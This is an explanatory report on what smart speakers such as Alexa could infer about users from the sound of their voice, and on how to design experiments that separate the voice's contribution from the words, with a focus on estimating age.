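# What smart speakers can infer from a user's voice, and how to test it apart from the words

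## How a smart speaker turns speech into data

A smart speaker is a voice-controlled loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. The software that responds to speech is called a voice assistant. Amazon's Echo speakers use Alexa, Google's use Gemini for Home, and Apple's use Siri. People use them to play music, switch lights, set timers and, increasingly, hold conversations. More than 600 million Alexa devices exist, according to *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division.

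A spoken request carries information in its words, which a perfect transcript would record, and in the voice, which is everything else in the sound of the person's speech, such as pitch, timbre, loudness, rhythm and breathiness. Estimating something about a person from the voice rather than the words is called paralinguistic inference. If a child and a grandparent asked for a timer in identical words, most people would still know which was which. A smart speaker can make the same distinction only if the voice contains the information and software extracts it. The result affects the user only if the company stores it or acts on it.

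### From the microphone to the stored record

Suppose someone says "Alexa, set a timer for 20 minutes" to an Echo. The words reveal almost nothing about the person, so anything the system learns about them from this request has to come from the voice or the account. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe most of the path the request takes.

The microphones turn changes in air pressure into a stream of numbers, commonly 16,000 per second in speech systems. Software on the device compares this stream with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, usually "Alexa". Amazon says that the device neither stores audio nor sends it to the cloud until it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. Then a light turns blue and the upload begins. The upload includes a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, so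 the device must always hold a moment of sound in memory. Joining Alexa+, the version of the assistant that Amazon rebuilt around large language models and introduced in 2025, switches on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word.

Amazon's servers then check the wake word again with more computing power, and stop processing the audio if the second check fails. If it succeeds, speech recognition software transcribes the recording. The system must then determine that the user wants a timer and that it should run for 20 minutes.

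In Alexa+, a language model does much of this work. Amazon's engineers explained the steps in a talk, and Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The model first picks an "expert", a tool for one kind of task, such as reminders or calendars. It then picks one of the expert's commands and fills in the details, such as the time. Some of this starts before the user has finished the sentence. The wake word alone triggers a lookup of the device's time zone and the user's account. Finally, speech synthesis software turns the reply into sound.

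Some audio processing happens in the home. The Echo Dot that Amazon (2026) announced in October has a chip that filters out background noise and improves conversation detection. This filtering may alter the sound before it reaches the cloud, so a voice-analysis system there might not receive exactly what the microphones picked up.

A request to set a timer leaves more than one record. By default, the user's history holds the recording, the transcript and Alexa's response. The timer is a separate record of an action, and Amazon says it may keep such records after a user deletes the recording and the transcript.

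### What the sound of a voice consists of

When a person speaks, air from the lungs passes between the vocal folds, two small bands of tissue in the larynx, and makes them vibrate. The number of times they open and close each second is the fundamental frequency, written F0 and measured in hertz. Listeners hear it as pitch. Longer and thicker folds vibrate more slowly, which is the main reason men's voices are usually lower than women's and children's.

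The buzz from the folds then travels through the vocal tract, which is the throat, mouth and nose. The tract strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, and the frequencies that it strengthens are the formants (F1, F2, F3 and so on). A rough model treats the tract as a tube, closed at the folds and open at the lips, which resonates at

c/4L, 3c/4L, 5c/4L, ...

where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. With c at 350 metres per second and a tube of 17.5 centimetres, the formants lie at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. A tube of 14 centimetres puts the first one at 625. Formants therefore carry some information about body size. They also carry the words, because a speaker makes different vowels by moving the tongue and lips and so changing the tube's shape. Comparing two people's formants makes little sense unless both are saying the same thing.

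No two cycles of the vocal folds are exactly alike. Jitter measures how much their duration varies from one to the next:

local jitter = (average difference between neighbouring cycles) ÷ (average length of a cycle)

A voice at 200 hertz has cycles of 5 milliseconds. If neighbouring cycles differ in length by 0.05 milliseconds on average, the jitter is 1%. Shimmer is the same calculation applied to the strength of the cycles. The harmonic-to-noise ratio compares the regular vibration with the noise around it, some of which is air leaking through vocal folds that do not close fully. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2026) points out that the recording channel also affects this ratio. The effect of a poor microphone can therefore be mistaken for a change in the voice.

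A person's breathing and the way they plan a sentence affect their speaking rate, measured in syllables or speech sounds per second, and the length and position of their pauses. The timer request has nine syllables after the wake word. It takes about two seconds to say and may contain no pause, so a short command offers much less of this kind of evidence than a conversation does.

### Learned embeddings

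Engineers once chose such measurements by hand, but many current systems learn their own. A neural network trained on large amounts of speech converts each short slice of sound into a list of numbers. Averaging these lists over an utterance gives a single list, one common form of speech embedding. Two utterances get similar embeddings when they are similar in ways the network has learned to detect. Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers, but researchers can look for speaker traits in them.

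Janse van Rensburg and colleagues studied WavLM, a speech model that learned from audio without labels. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. The strongest direction in WavLM's embeddings tracked pitch, gender and jitter, and the second tracked loudness and speaking rate. The researchers then shifted embeddings along the first direction and turned them back into sound. The average pitch moved between 100 and 300 hertz, while loudness changed by only about 5 decibels. Jitter and shimmer did not change systematically. The correlations come from only 100 hand-picked utterances by ten speakers, but the pitch experiment is good evidence that the embeddings hold pitch in a form that software can use.

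### Recognising a person and describing one

Speaker recognition identifies a person by comparing a new voice with stored samples. Trait inference produces a description, such as "probably over 60" or "sounds tired", and can do so without a stored sample of that person's voice.

Amazon's voice ID is speaker recognition. When a user sets it up, Amazon builds an "acoustic model" of the user's voice characteristics from recordings, stores it in the cloud and updates it over time. Alexa can then greet the user by name and personalise its answers. A parent can also create a voice ID for a child, and Alexa then provides a children's version of the service when it recognises that voice. The parent supplies the child's age, and Alexa uses the voice only to look it up. Amazon's description of voice ID does not mention estimating age, health or mood.

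The two tasks are technically close, however. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) took embeddings from 11 general speech models and five models built only to recognise speakers. They trained a small classifier on each model's embeddings to predict one attribute at a time. If a simple classifier succeeds, the information must be easy to extract from the embedding. The table gives the accuracy on test clips for the large version of WavLM and the range across the five speaker-recognition models.

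| Attribute | WavLM-Large | Speaker-recognition models |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker identity | 99.5% | 98.0–99.0% |
| Gender | 99.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Pitch (high, normal, low) | 92.5% | 79.0–86.5% |
| Tempo (high, normal, low) | 86.0% | 67.5–71.5% |
| Energy (high, normal, low) | 72.0% | 63.5–67.0% |
| Emotion (eight labels) | 94.0% | 84.5–93.0% |

Embeddings made only to tell speakers apart also reveal gender almost perfectly, and pitch to a large extent. The emotion result is much less reliable, because emotional recordings made up only 16% of the data and the rest were labeled "neutral" by default. If the test clips had the same mix, a classifier that always answered "neutral" would score at least 84%. There were also only 200 test clips, and the classifiers had evidently been trained on the same speakers, since they could identify nearly all of them. The results show that embeddings of familiar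 voices retain traits of the speaker, but not how well the same classifiers would describe a stranger.

### Two designs for the assistant

Voice assistants have traditionally worked as a cascade, a chain of separate models. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Amazon Nova Sonic voice model* (2025) describes the usual order: a recognition model transcribes the audio, a language model generates a reply from the transcript, and a third model converts the reply to speech. If the transcription is equally accurate, the language model receives the same text from a child and an 80-year-old who say the same words. Inferring anything from the voice itself requires a separate component that analyzes the audio. The company can add one, since the recording is already on its servers.

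An audio language model takes in the sound directly. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: an acoustic encoder that turns sound into embeddings, a projector that converts these into a form the language model can accept, and the language model that produces the answer. The voice can then influence the reply without any extra component, but how much it does so has to be measured. Some designs compress the sound into a limited set of discrete units, and Luo and colleagues warn that this can discard acoustic cues that a continuous representation would keep.

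Amazon released Nova Sonic, a model of this second type, to outside developers in April 2025. The model joins a speech encoder, a language model and a speech generator in one system. In the technical report, Amazon says that it trained the model to preserve tone, prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) and speaking style, and that the model adapts its delivery to the user's. In its press release, Amazon argues that cascades of separate models lose these features.

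### Which design the current assistants use

Alexa+ works as a cascade in at least one case, when a user taps the microphone on the Alexa.com website. Amazon transcribes the speech, shows the text for review and deletes the audio. The user then submits the text as if they had typed it, so the language model receives no sound.

Amazon's descriptions don't establish whether the language model behind an Echo receives speech directly or only a transcript. VentureBeat reported in April 2025 that Alexa+ already contained Nova Sonic's speech encoder and speech synthesiser, and GeekWire also reported that Alexa+ used components of the model. But the encoder could feed either a transcription model or a language model. Engadget's launch coverage, *Alexa+ is a smarter, more conversational AI version of Amazon's digital assistant*, went further, reporting that the model behind Alexa+ can detect tone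 and mood and respond accordingly. Amazon's FAQs give a more modest example, in which Alexa sounds excited or empathetic because the user's favourite team has won or lost, which it could do from the words and the score alone.

The engineers' talk is some evidence for a cascade, since it describes recognising the speech first and the language model choosing tools afterwards. Amazon's transcript of each request is only weak evidence for one, because Nova Sonic also produces a transcript so that developers can connect it to other software.

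A smart speaker may not process every request in the same way. In Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026), the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa says that the assistant uses more than 70 models, and AWS says that Alexa+ routes each request to whichever model or service suits it best. It could handle a timer request using a transcript but send a long conversation to a model that receives sound. A test that uses only short commands might then miss a part of the system that responds to the user's voice.

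The evidence on Alexa+ does not apply to Gemini for Home or Siri, and this report does not determine how either is designed. Google has models that accept speech, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Amazon compared with Nova Sonic. However, this does not establish how Gemini for Home processes speech, just as the existence of Nova Sonic does not establish how an Echo does.

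## What "from the voice alone" means, and how recorded speech can show it

The claim that a smart speaker can tell a user's age from the voice may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

- The voice carries information about age. Recordings of people of known age can establish this, provided that nothing except their voices could explain the result.
- Some model can extract the information. The evidence is a model that predicts the ages of people who were absent from its training data.
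- A particular product extracts it. Showing this takes company documents, access to the software or an experiment on the product itself.
- The company stores the result or acts on it. Signs of this would be a label on the user's profile, a different reply or a different advertisement.

Good evidence that a product infers something from the voice also supports the more basic claims, such as that the voice carries that information, but evidence for those claims doesn't show that any product makes the inference. In Nautilus' *Your Voice Gives Away Valuable Personal Information* (2026), Tom Bäckström, a professor of speech technology at Aalto University in Finland, makes a claim about the signal when he says that speech contains information about health, cultural background and education. The article also warns that companies could one day use recordings to raise insurance premiums, but it names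 no product that does this.

A model can even contain information that doesn't affect its answers. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same sentences spoken in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. A simple classifier attached to each model's best-performing internal layer identified the style 82–85% of the time. When the researchers asked three of the models to describe the tone, the answers were right only 20–54% of the time. Finding information about a trait inside a product's model would therefore not show that the product uses it.

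Storing a recording of a user's voice is different from storing an estimate of the user's age, though Amazon could run an age model on the recording years later.

### What the sound adds to the words

Both words and voice can help identify a speaker. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (Bäckström, Nguyen and Rech, 2025) measured how much different features help. Pitch helped least, linguistic style helped more, and embeddings made for recognising speakers helped most. A model that receives audio has access to all of these, so its success does not show which it used.

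Information theory offers a way to separate them. Let A be a trait such as age group, S the recorded sound and W the transcript. The mutual information between A and S is the average amount by which S reduces uncertainty about A:

I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H(A) is the uncertainty before anyone hears the recording, and H(A|S) is what remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A perfect transcript is a function of the sound: anyone who has the recording could in principle write it out. Adding and subtracting H(A|W), the uncertainty that remains after reading the transcript, therefore splits the information into two parts:

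I(A;S) = [H(A) − H(A|W)] + [H(A|W) − H(A|S)] = I(A;W) + I(A;S|W)

For prediction, "from the voice alone" means what the sound adds for someone who already has the words, once background noise is excluded. This is separate from what the words themselves reveal.

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (2025), Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues estimated both parts using English sentences from television and podcasts. They trained some classifiers on transcripts and others on audio, then used the errors of the best ones to estimate the remaining uncertainty. The sound added 0.20 bits of information about whether a sentence was sarcastic, out of a possible 1 bit. It added 0.46 bits about emotion and 0.38 bits about whether the sentence was a question. For sarcasm and emotion, audio carried more than ten times as much information as the text. For questions it carried 2.4 times as much, because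 word order often shows that a sentence is a question. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to what the melody and rhythm of speech add about grammar.

Such estimates depend on the classifiers. Yadavalli and colleagues used the GPT-2 family for text. With a stronger language model, the words might provide more information, which would lower the estimate of what the sound adds.

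The voice can also add much less information than it carries, because some of that information is also in the words. *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) measures an overlap of this kind. If every old person asked for a pill reminder and no young person did, the transcript would be enough to tell the two groups apart, so the sound would add nothing, even if the speakers' voices also revealed their age.

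### The pill-reminder example

A less extreme version shows how a model can appear to use the voice when it does not. Half of the speakers in a dataset are old. Of the old, 80% ask for a pill reminder and 20% ask for a timer. Of the young, 20% ask for a pill reminder and 80% ask for a timer. A model receives the audio and learns to answer "old" for every pill reminder and "young" for every timer. Its accuracy is

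0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 80%

The model takes in sound and is usually right about age, but it doesn't use the voice. A text model given the transcripts would also score 80%. If everyone instead reads "set a timer for 20 minutes", the audio model answers "young" every time and its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

Comparing accuracy on audio with accuracy on transcripts can also miss a real effect of the voice. Suppose the voices in this dataset contain a cue that points to the right age group for 70% of speakers, whatever they ask for. When the cue and the words disagree, the model does best to follow the words, which are right more often, so accuracy stays at 80%. But the cue still adds about 0.08 bits of information about age group, because the model can assign a higher probability to its answer when voice and words agree.

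This gain does show up in the AUC, which rises from 0.80 to 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, here an old speaker, above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The cue is even clearer in the same-sentence test, where accuracy is 70% instead of 50%.

Everyone who uses a given smart speaker says the same wake word, so the device receives something close to a same-sentence test every day. Any difference between household members' recordings must therefore come from the voice or its surroundings. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026) uses recordings of one wake phrase, labelled with each person's sex, age band and accent, to check whether detection works equally well for each group. A researcher could use the same kind of data to test age prediction, though this collection includes few people under 20 or over 51. A wake word is also even shorter than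 a timer request, so it offers little evidence from rhythm or pauses.

### When a different voice changes the output

The information measure suits a dataset of people whose traits are known. A product needs a different definition, because an outsider sees only what goes in and what comes out. Let f(w, v) be the output when voice v says words w. The output could be a reply, a profile label or an estimated age, expressed as a number. The effect of an old-sounding voice is

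Δ(w) = average f(w, old-sounding voices) − average f(w, young-sounding voices)

Both sides of the comparison use the same words. Each average covers several voices and repeated trials, because an assistant may answer the same request differently each time. If the averages differ by more than this ordinary variation, the output depends on the voice. A researcher can do the calculation without knowing anyone's true age, on either a live device or a model in a laboratory.

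Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, reversed this experiment by keeping the voices fixed and changing the topic. They had male and female synthetic voices read passages on stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine subjects, then asked five audio models for the speaker's gender. The topic should not have affected the answers, but it did for every model. OpenAI's model was wrong for 2% of recordings in which voice and stereotype agreed and 90% of those in which they conflicted. Testing it only on recordings in which they agreed would have made it look almost perfect at recognising gender from the voice.

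A system can also react strongly to an old-sounding voice and still be wrong about the speaker's age. Skoog Waller, Eriksson and Sörqvist (2015) showed this with human listeners in *Can you hear my age?*. They recorded 36 Swedish speakers, from their twenties to their sixties, reading the same 35-word text, then made one version of each recording 10% faster and another 10% slower without changing the pitch. The 81 listeners gave lower ages to the fast versions and higher ages to the slow ones, but their answers were often far off. The average error was about 8 years for the youngest group of speakers and 14.5 for the oldest.

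The same gap can occur in software. A system might label everyone who speaks slowly as old and everyone else as young. Slowing a fast speaker's recording enough would then change the label every time, which is the largest possible effect. But if 60% of old people and 40% of young people speak slowly, and the groups are equally large, the label is right for only 60% of users. In another population, it might be right for half. A voice-switching experiment measures how the system treats people who sound old, but finding out whether they are old requires real speakers with known ages.

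People can also deliberately change how old they sound. *Vocal Age Disguise* (Skoog Waller and Eriksson, 2016) studied speakers who tried to do this. A recording of an actor putting on an old voice can therefore show how a system reacts to a voice that sounds old, but it is poorly suited to testing how accurately the system judges age.

### Where the words end and the voice begins

Both definitions need a boundary between words and voice, which depends on what the transcript includes. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (2026) distinguishes verbatim transcripts from "intended" ones. An intended transcript leaves out "um" and half-finished words, reduces repetitions and false starts to what the speaker meant to say, and drops tags for sounds such as coughs. An "um" therefore counts as part of the words only if the transcript is verbatim; otherwise it counts as part of the voice.

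A verbatim transcript without sound tags is the better standard here, because "um" is something the person said. The table applies this standard to the hard cases.

| Case | Where it belongs | How to handle it when comparing voices |
|---|---|---|
| "Um" and repeated words | Words | Put them in every version or in none |
| Silent pauses | Voice | Report their effect separately from that of pitch or timbre |
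| Speaking rate | Voice | Compare people on the same sentence, since some phrases are slower to say |
| Accent | Voice | Balance it across groups if the question is about another trait, such as age |
| Dialect words | Words | Leave them out of the script |
| A cough | Voice, although it is not speech | Remove it unless the question is about illness |
| Television in the background | Neither | Use the same background for everyone |
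| Time of day | Neither, and not part of the sound | Make requests from all groups at the same times |

Automatic transcripts blur the boundary between voice and words by omitting many fillers, such as "uh" and "um". Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, found that Qwen3-ASR, a recent speech recogniser, wrote down only 6.6% of the fillers in a set of meetings, and 22.9% on a benchmark in which one speaker read out conversational transcripts. In a sample of meeting speech, the filler was among the recogniser's five most likely next tokens at 77% of the places where one occurred, so it had usually detected the sounds it left out. A study that used these transcripts as W would count most of the "um"s as part of the voice. It might then report that the voice reveals hesitation, when a verbatim transcript would have revealed it too.

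Recognition errors can carry information from the voice into the transcript. *WhisperD* (2025) describes a case in which Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turned "uh distinct" into "staked". Whisper's accuracy also varies with the speaker's first language, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), so a text classifier could detect accent, a feature of the voice, from the pattern of mistakes. For scripted speech, the remedy is to use the script as the transcript and check by ear that each speaker followed it.

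The television raises a problem for the formula itself. A recording contains words W, voice V and background B, so what the sound adds to the words has two sources:

I(A;S|W) = I(A;V|W) + I(A;B|V,W)

Only the first of these terms comes from the voice. Yadavalli and colleagues expected the remainder to be small in their study, because background noise, accent and the speaker's identity should have little to do with sarcasm. That assumption is reasonable for sarcasm but not for age or health. A television programme in the background may suggest the viewer's age, and accent and identity are among the things a study of voices examines.

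The formula does not include time of day. An assistant has access to the time of each request, and if older users tend to ask for the weather at six in the morning, the time alone could help it guess a user's age. If an experiment tested old voices in the morning and young ones at night, researchers could mistake the effect of the time for an effect of the voice.

### Giving everyone the same words

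The most direct way to rule out the words is to have every speaker read the same sentence. This makes I(A;W) zero, so any success must come from the voice or the recording conditions. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (Combei, 2025) points out that when actors say one sentence with several emotions, the text gives a classifier no information about which emotion is being expressed.

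However, someone with poor eyesight may stumble when reading aloud, and the model may respond to the stumbling. If the person misreads a word, the words no longer match either. The score also may not carry over to ordinary speech. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the speaking styles of two clips with 83.8% accuracy when the words matched, and did much worse when they differed. But it was better at judging which clip stressed a given word when the sentences differed (56.4%) than when they matched (43.5%). A same-sentence result can therefore overstate or understate how well a model would do on everyday requests.

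Sustained vowels remove the words entirely. Each speaker holds a sound such as "ah" for a few seconds. Because everyone makes the same sound, a researcher can fairly compare formants, and the long, steady vibration suits measurements of jitter and shimmer. However, these recordings don't capture speaking rate, pauses or intonation. Inferring a trait from sustained vowels would show that the voice carries it, but people don't talk to smart speakers this way, and a two-second command might not contain enough steady sound to reveal the same trait.

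### The transcript-only baseline

When people say different things, a researcher can instead measure the transcript-only baseline, which is the score a model reaches when given only the transcript. In the pill-reminder example the baseline is 80%, so 80% accuracy from an audio model is no evidence that it uses the voice. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) cites a real case in which audio models asked who said what in a dialogue did about as well as a system with only the transcript.

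Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, made this comparison more carefully. They put each question to a model with five inputs: the question alone, the transcript, a synthetic reading of the transcript, the original recording, and the transcript together with the recording. They had a female and a male synthetic voice each read every transcript and averaged the two scores, so a model that guesses gender from the synthetic voice would be right half the time.

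The researchers calculated the benefit of the original sound, which they call the recording gain, in two ways:

S = accuracy with the recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading

H = accuracy with transcript and recording − accuracy with the transcript

(S here is their name for a gain in accuracy, not the recorded sound.) Synthetic speech differs from natural speech in more than the speaker's traits, which weakens the first measure. The second measure is weaker because it also depends on how well a model combines text with audio. Agreement between the two is better evidence than either alone.

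On questions about properties of a whole recording, such as the speaker, the emotion or the setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75.3% correctly from the original audio and about 48% correctly from the synthetic readings. Only the 27.7-point difference depends on the original sound. That sound includes the background as well as the voice, because a synthetic reading removes both.

The baseline's accuracy depends on the transcript and the text model. Combei predicted emotions in dialogue from words alone and scored 51.7 out of 100 with Whisper's transcripts and 60.9 with manual ones. Subtracting the lower score from an audio model's score would have attributed about nine points to the voice that the words account for.

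### Filtering out the words

A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies of a recording. When the cut-off is 500 Hz, listeners can identify almost no words, but pitch, loudness and rhythm remain, according to *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, which used this method. *Sound frequency affects speech emotion perception* also reports that a steep filter near 500 Hz preserves most cues to intonation and rhythm. Some social information remains too. *Perception in Black and White*, in discussing how people judge a speaker's ethnicity, notes that listeners in earlier studies were only somewhat less accurate with filtered speech than with the original.

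Filtering has an advantage over scripted sentences because it works on natural conversation, but it also removes the higher formants and much of the noise that makes a voice breathy. It may weaken the first formant too, which can lie close to the cut-off. That formant is higher in a shorter vocal tract, so the filter may weaken it more for a small person than for a large one. If a model can no longer tell old voices from young ones after filtering, the missing frequencies may have carried the difference.

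Software can sometimes recognize speech that people can't understand. In *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?*, Liu, Vunderink and colleagues (2024) tested clean recordings sampled 800 times a second, which keep only frequencies up to 400 Hz. Whisper got more than 97% of the words wrong. After a second program guessed the missing high frequencies, some words became recoverable, though most were common ones such as "the" that reveal little. Six human listeners did slightly worse than Whisper on the restored audio, so checking a filter by ear is not enough.

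The amount of speech that survives filtering can also differ between speakers. *CLEAR* (Chhaglani, Kandepuneni and colleagues, 2026) used Kirigami, which detects and removes speech, at one fixed setting. After filtering, a recogniser's error rate for individual speech sounds was 0.61 for a man with a Canadian accent and 0.94 for a man with a German accent. If one group's words survive better than another's, the filter adds a new difference between the groups. A sensible check is to run a strong recogniser on the filtered audio and see whether its output still predicts the trait. Even when the words are hidden, the audio can still reveal traits such as gender and age. Among the methods *FeatureSense* (2025) compared, Kirigami leaked the least speech but the most information about such traits.

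### Keeping speakers and recording conditions apart

Removing the words does not stop a model from recognising individual people. Suppose a dataset has ten clips from each speaker and a researcher divides the clips at random into training and test sets. Most speakers will then appear in both sets. The model can learn that a certain voice belongs to a 72-year-old and predict that age for the same voice in the test set, without learning anything about how age affects a voice.

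A speaker-disjoint split prevents this by keeping everyone who appears in training out of the test. With few speakers, a researcher can train on all but one person, test on the person left out, and repeat this for each speaker. Koduru and colleagues did this in their study of speaking styles. Certainty then depends on the number of people tested rather than the number of clips, so a thousand recordings of three test speakers still provide little evidence about the population.

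Speaker-disjoint splits don't remove differences that all members of a group share. If the old speakers used one microphone and the young speakers another, a model can use the microphone to tell the groups apart, even for speakers who weren't in its training data. The microphone is then a confound, which is something that differs between the groups and could produce the result by itself.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for confounds by giving classifiers only the parts of recordings in which software had detected no speech. In a collection of recordings of people who stutter, the classifiers could use these gaps to predict where a recording was made, with an F1 score of 0.89 out of 1. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

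The usual remedy is matching, which means selecting speakers so that each group has the same mix of microphones, rooms, sexes, accents and anything else that might matter. But matching covers only the differences that someone thought to record. Neurovoz, a Spanish dataset of 112 people with and without Parkinson's disease, was reportedly recorded with the same equipment and in the same surroundings for everyone. With one set of acoustic features, Jouaiti and Ma's classifier still scored 0.71 on the gaps, against 0.72 on the full recordings, even though no speaker appeared in both training and test.

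That result suggests the dataset may be flawed, but it does not prove that the voices were irrelevant. With a different set of features, a model scored 0.75 on the full recordings and 0.65 on the gaps. The gaps may also have contained breathing or faint speech that the software missed, and the test group, a fifth of the 112 speakers, was only about 22 people. Running a model on the gaps is still an easy way to check any matched dataset. If the score is high, the researcher should find out why before attributing the result on the full recordings to the voice.

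Some differences between speakers cannot be matched. People who are 75 and 30 today grew up in different decades, so an age effect may partly reflect a change in accent between generations. Recordings of the same people decades apart would hold the generation constant, but they would usually be made with different microphones.

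## Age

The voice changes most in childhood and adolescence, while the body is growing, and then again in old age.

### From childhood to old age

Young children have short, thin vocal folds, so their pitch usually lies between about 250 and 300 hertz. Boys and girls of the same age sound much alike. Children's vocal tracts are also short, which raises their formants. A 12-centimetre tract puts the first formant near 730 hertz. Children also speak faster and more evenly as they gain control of the tongue and lips. *Phone Duration Modeling for Speaker Age Estimation in Children* (2021) used this kind of change to estimate children's ages from the durations of individual speech sounds alone.

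At puberty, testosterone makes a boy's vocal folds longer and thicker, and his larynx moves down the neck, which lengthens his vocal tract. His pitch falls by about an octave and settles near 120 hertz. A girl's vocal folds grow less, and her pitch falls by only a few semitones, to roughly 200 hertz, so age is harder to hear in teenage girls. Listeners persistently underestimate how old they are, according to the same 2021 paper.

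Voices settle at about 18 and start to change noticeably again from around 60, according to *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In old age, many men's vocal folds lose muscle and become thinner, so their pitch tends to rise. Women's folds tend to thicken after the menopause, as hormone levels change, and their pitch falls. Voices of both sexes can become hoarse or breathy because the folds no longer close fully, and older people usually speak more slowly. A higher pitch can therefore be a sign of age in a man but of youth in a woman. Partly for this reason, Feng and colleagues trained their models to predict age and sex together, as Kang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had done in *SVLDL*.

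### How closely models estimate an adult's age

Researchers usually compare a model's estimates with chronological age, the time since birth. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap, in years, between estimated and actual age. In *Demographic Attributes Prediction from Speech Using WavLM Embeddings*, Yang, Thebaud and Dehak (2025) fed embeddings from WavLM into small neural networks and tested the networks on three collections of recordings. The clip lengths below are averages calculated from the total hours of test audio.

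| Collection | Type of speech | Average clip | Test speakers | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | Read sentences | 3 seconds | 168 | 4.94 years |
| Speech Accent Archive | One paragraph, the same for everyone | 27 seconds | 428 | 5.21 years |
| VoxCeleb2 | YouTube videos | 8 seconds | 84 | 5.45 years |

The Speech Accent Archive comes closest to a test of the voice alone, because everyone reads the same words. Its training and test speakers add up to 2,140, the number of people in the whole archive, so no one is in both groups. The counts for TIMIT also suggest that the two groups share no speakers, but the counts for VoxCeleb2 do not show whether they do. The table gives the best result for each collection. Other combinations of network and training data had larger errors, up to 7.1 years on TIMIT.

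A mean error is hard to interpret without knowing the spread of ages. If everyone in a test is between 25 and 35, answering "30" every time is never wrong by more than five years. TIMIT's speakers are mostly in their twenties and thirties, so the 4.94-year error on TIMIT is less impressive than it looks. The result on VoxCeleb2 is better evidence of progress, since an earlier method had an error of 9.4 years on that collection. Kang and colleagues put the average error of human listeners at about ten years for adults and one year for children.

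Feng and colleagues think estimating an exact age is the wrong task, because anatomy, sex and speaking habits all affect how a voice ages, and listeners hear age in broad ranges. They instead sorted adults into three bands: under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60. The best single model, built on the largest version of Whisper, identified the correct band for 69.5% of clips lasting 3 to 15 seconds, compared with 59.3% for a model designed to recognise speakers. The best model's F1 score, averaged equally across the bands, was only 0.64, which suggests it did worse on the smaller groups. The researchers used standard divisions of the TIMIT and VoxCeleb data, but could not rule out that some of the recordings were in Whisper's original training data.

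Age bands do not remove the difficulty, because a boundary at 30 still puts a 29-year-old and a 31-year-old in different bands. Kang and colleagues' model instead gives a probability for every age. The spread of those probabilities varies with the recording, so the model can distinguish a voice that is clearly about 40 from one that could belong to anyone between 30 and 55.

Perceived age, or how old a person sounds to others, can differ from real age. *Perceptual Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice Disguise by Age Modification* (2018) compared speakers' real ages with listeners' estimates. The gap varied from speaker to speaker, but the researchers considered the listeners consistent for most of them. Some people therefore reliably sound older or younger than they are, and an assistant that adapted to perceived age would keep treating them as the wrong age.

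### Short commands and distant microphones

Feng and colleagues discarded every clip shorter than three seconds, arguing that nobody can reliably estimate a speaker's traits from so little speech. That cutoff would exclude a timer request. The TIMIT result suggests that about three seconds can be informative when people read aloud in good recording conditions, but a hurried command in a kitchen gives a model less information.

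Stewart, Kraus and colleagues tested the effect of clip length in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026). They asked general-purpose audio models whether the speaker was over 13, using recordings of about 30 seconds from children aged roughly 8 to 11 and the same recordings cut to six seconds. With the shorter clips, the share of wrong answers rose from 11.6% to 15.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 5.0% to 29.7% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. It rose from 2.5% to 42.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview, since retired, but that model gave a usable answer to only about a third of the questions on short clips. Models built for age estimation might lose less accuracy.

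A smart speaker can make up for short commands by combining many of them, particularly if it recognises who is speaking. This reduces errors that vary from one command to the next, but not the error that arises when a person consistently sounds older or younger than they are. If a model's mean error is five years on a single command, and half of the error variance comes from the command and half from the person's voice, the mean error falls to about 3.6 years after 20 commands. It would not fall below 3.5 years however many commands were combined.

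When a user moves from 30 centimetres to 3 metres away from the microphone, the sound that reaches it directly weakens by about 20 decibels, while reflections from the walls stay roughly as loud. The reflections fill in pauses and blur one cycle of the vocal folds into the next. Distance should therefore distort measurements of jitter, shimmer and the harmonic-to-noise ratio more than those of average pitch.

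Developers can prepare a model for such conditions. Kang and colleagues added artificial noise and echo to their training recordings. They also stretched the recordings in time, which makes a model rely less on speaking rate. *Phone Duration Modeling for Speaker Age Estimation in Children* advises against stretching children's recordings, because speaking rate is a clue to age.

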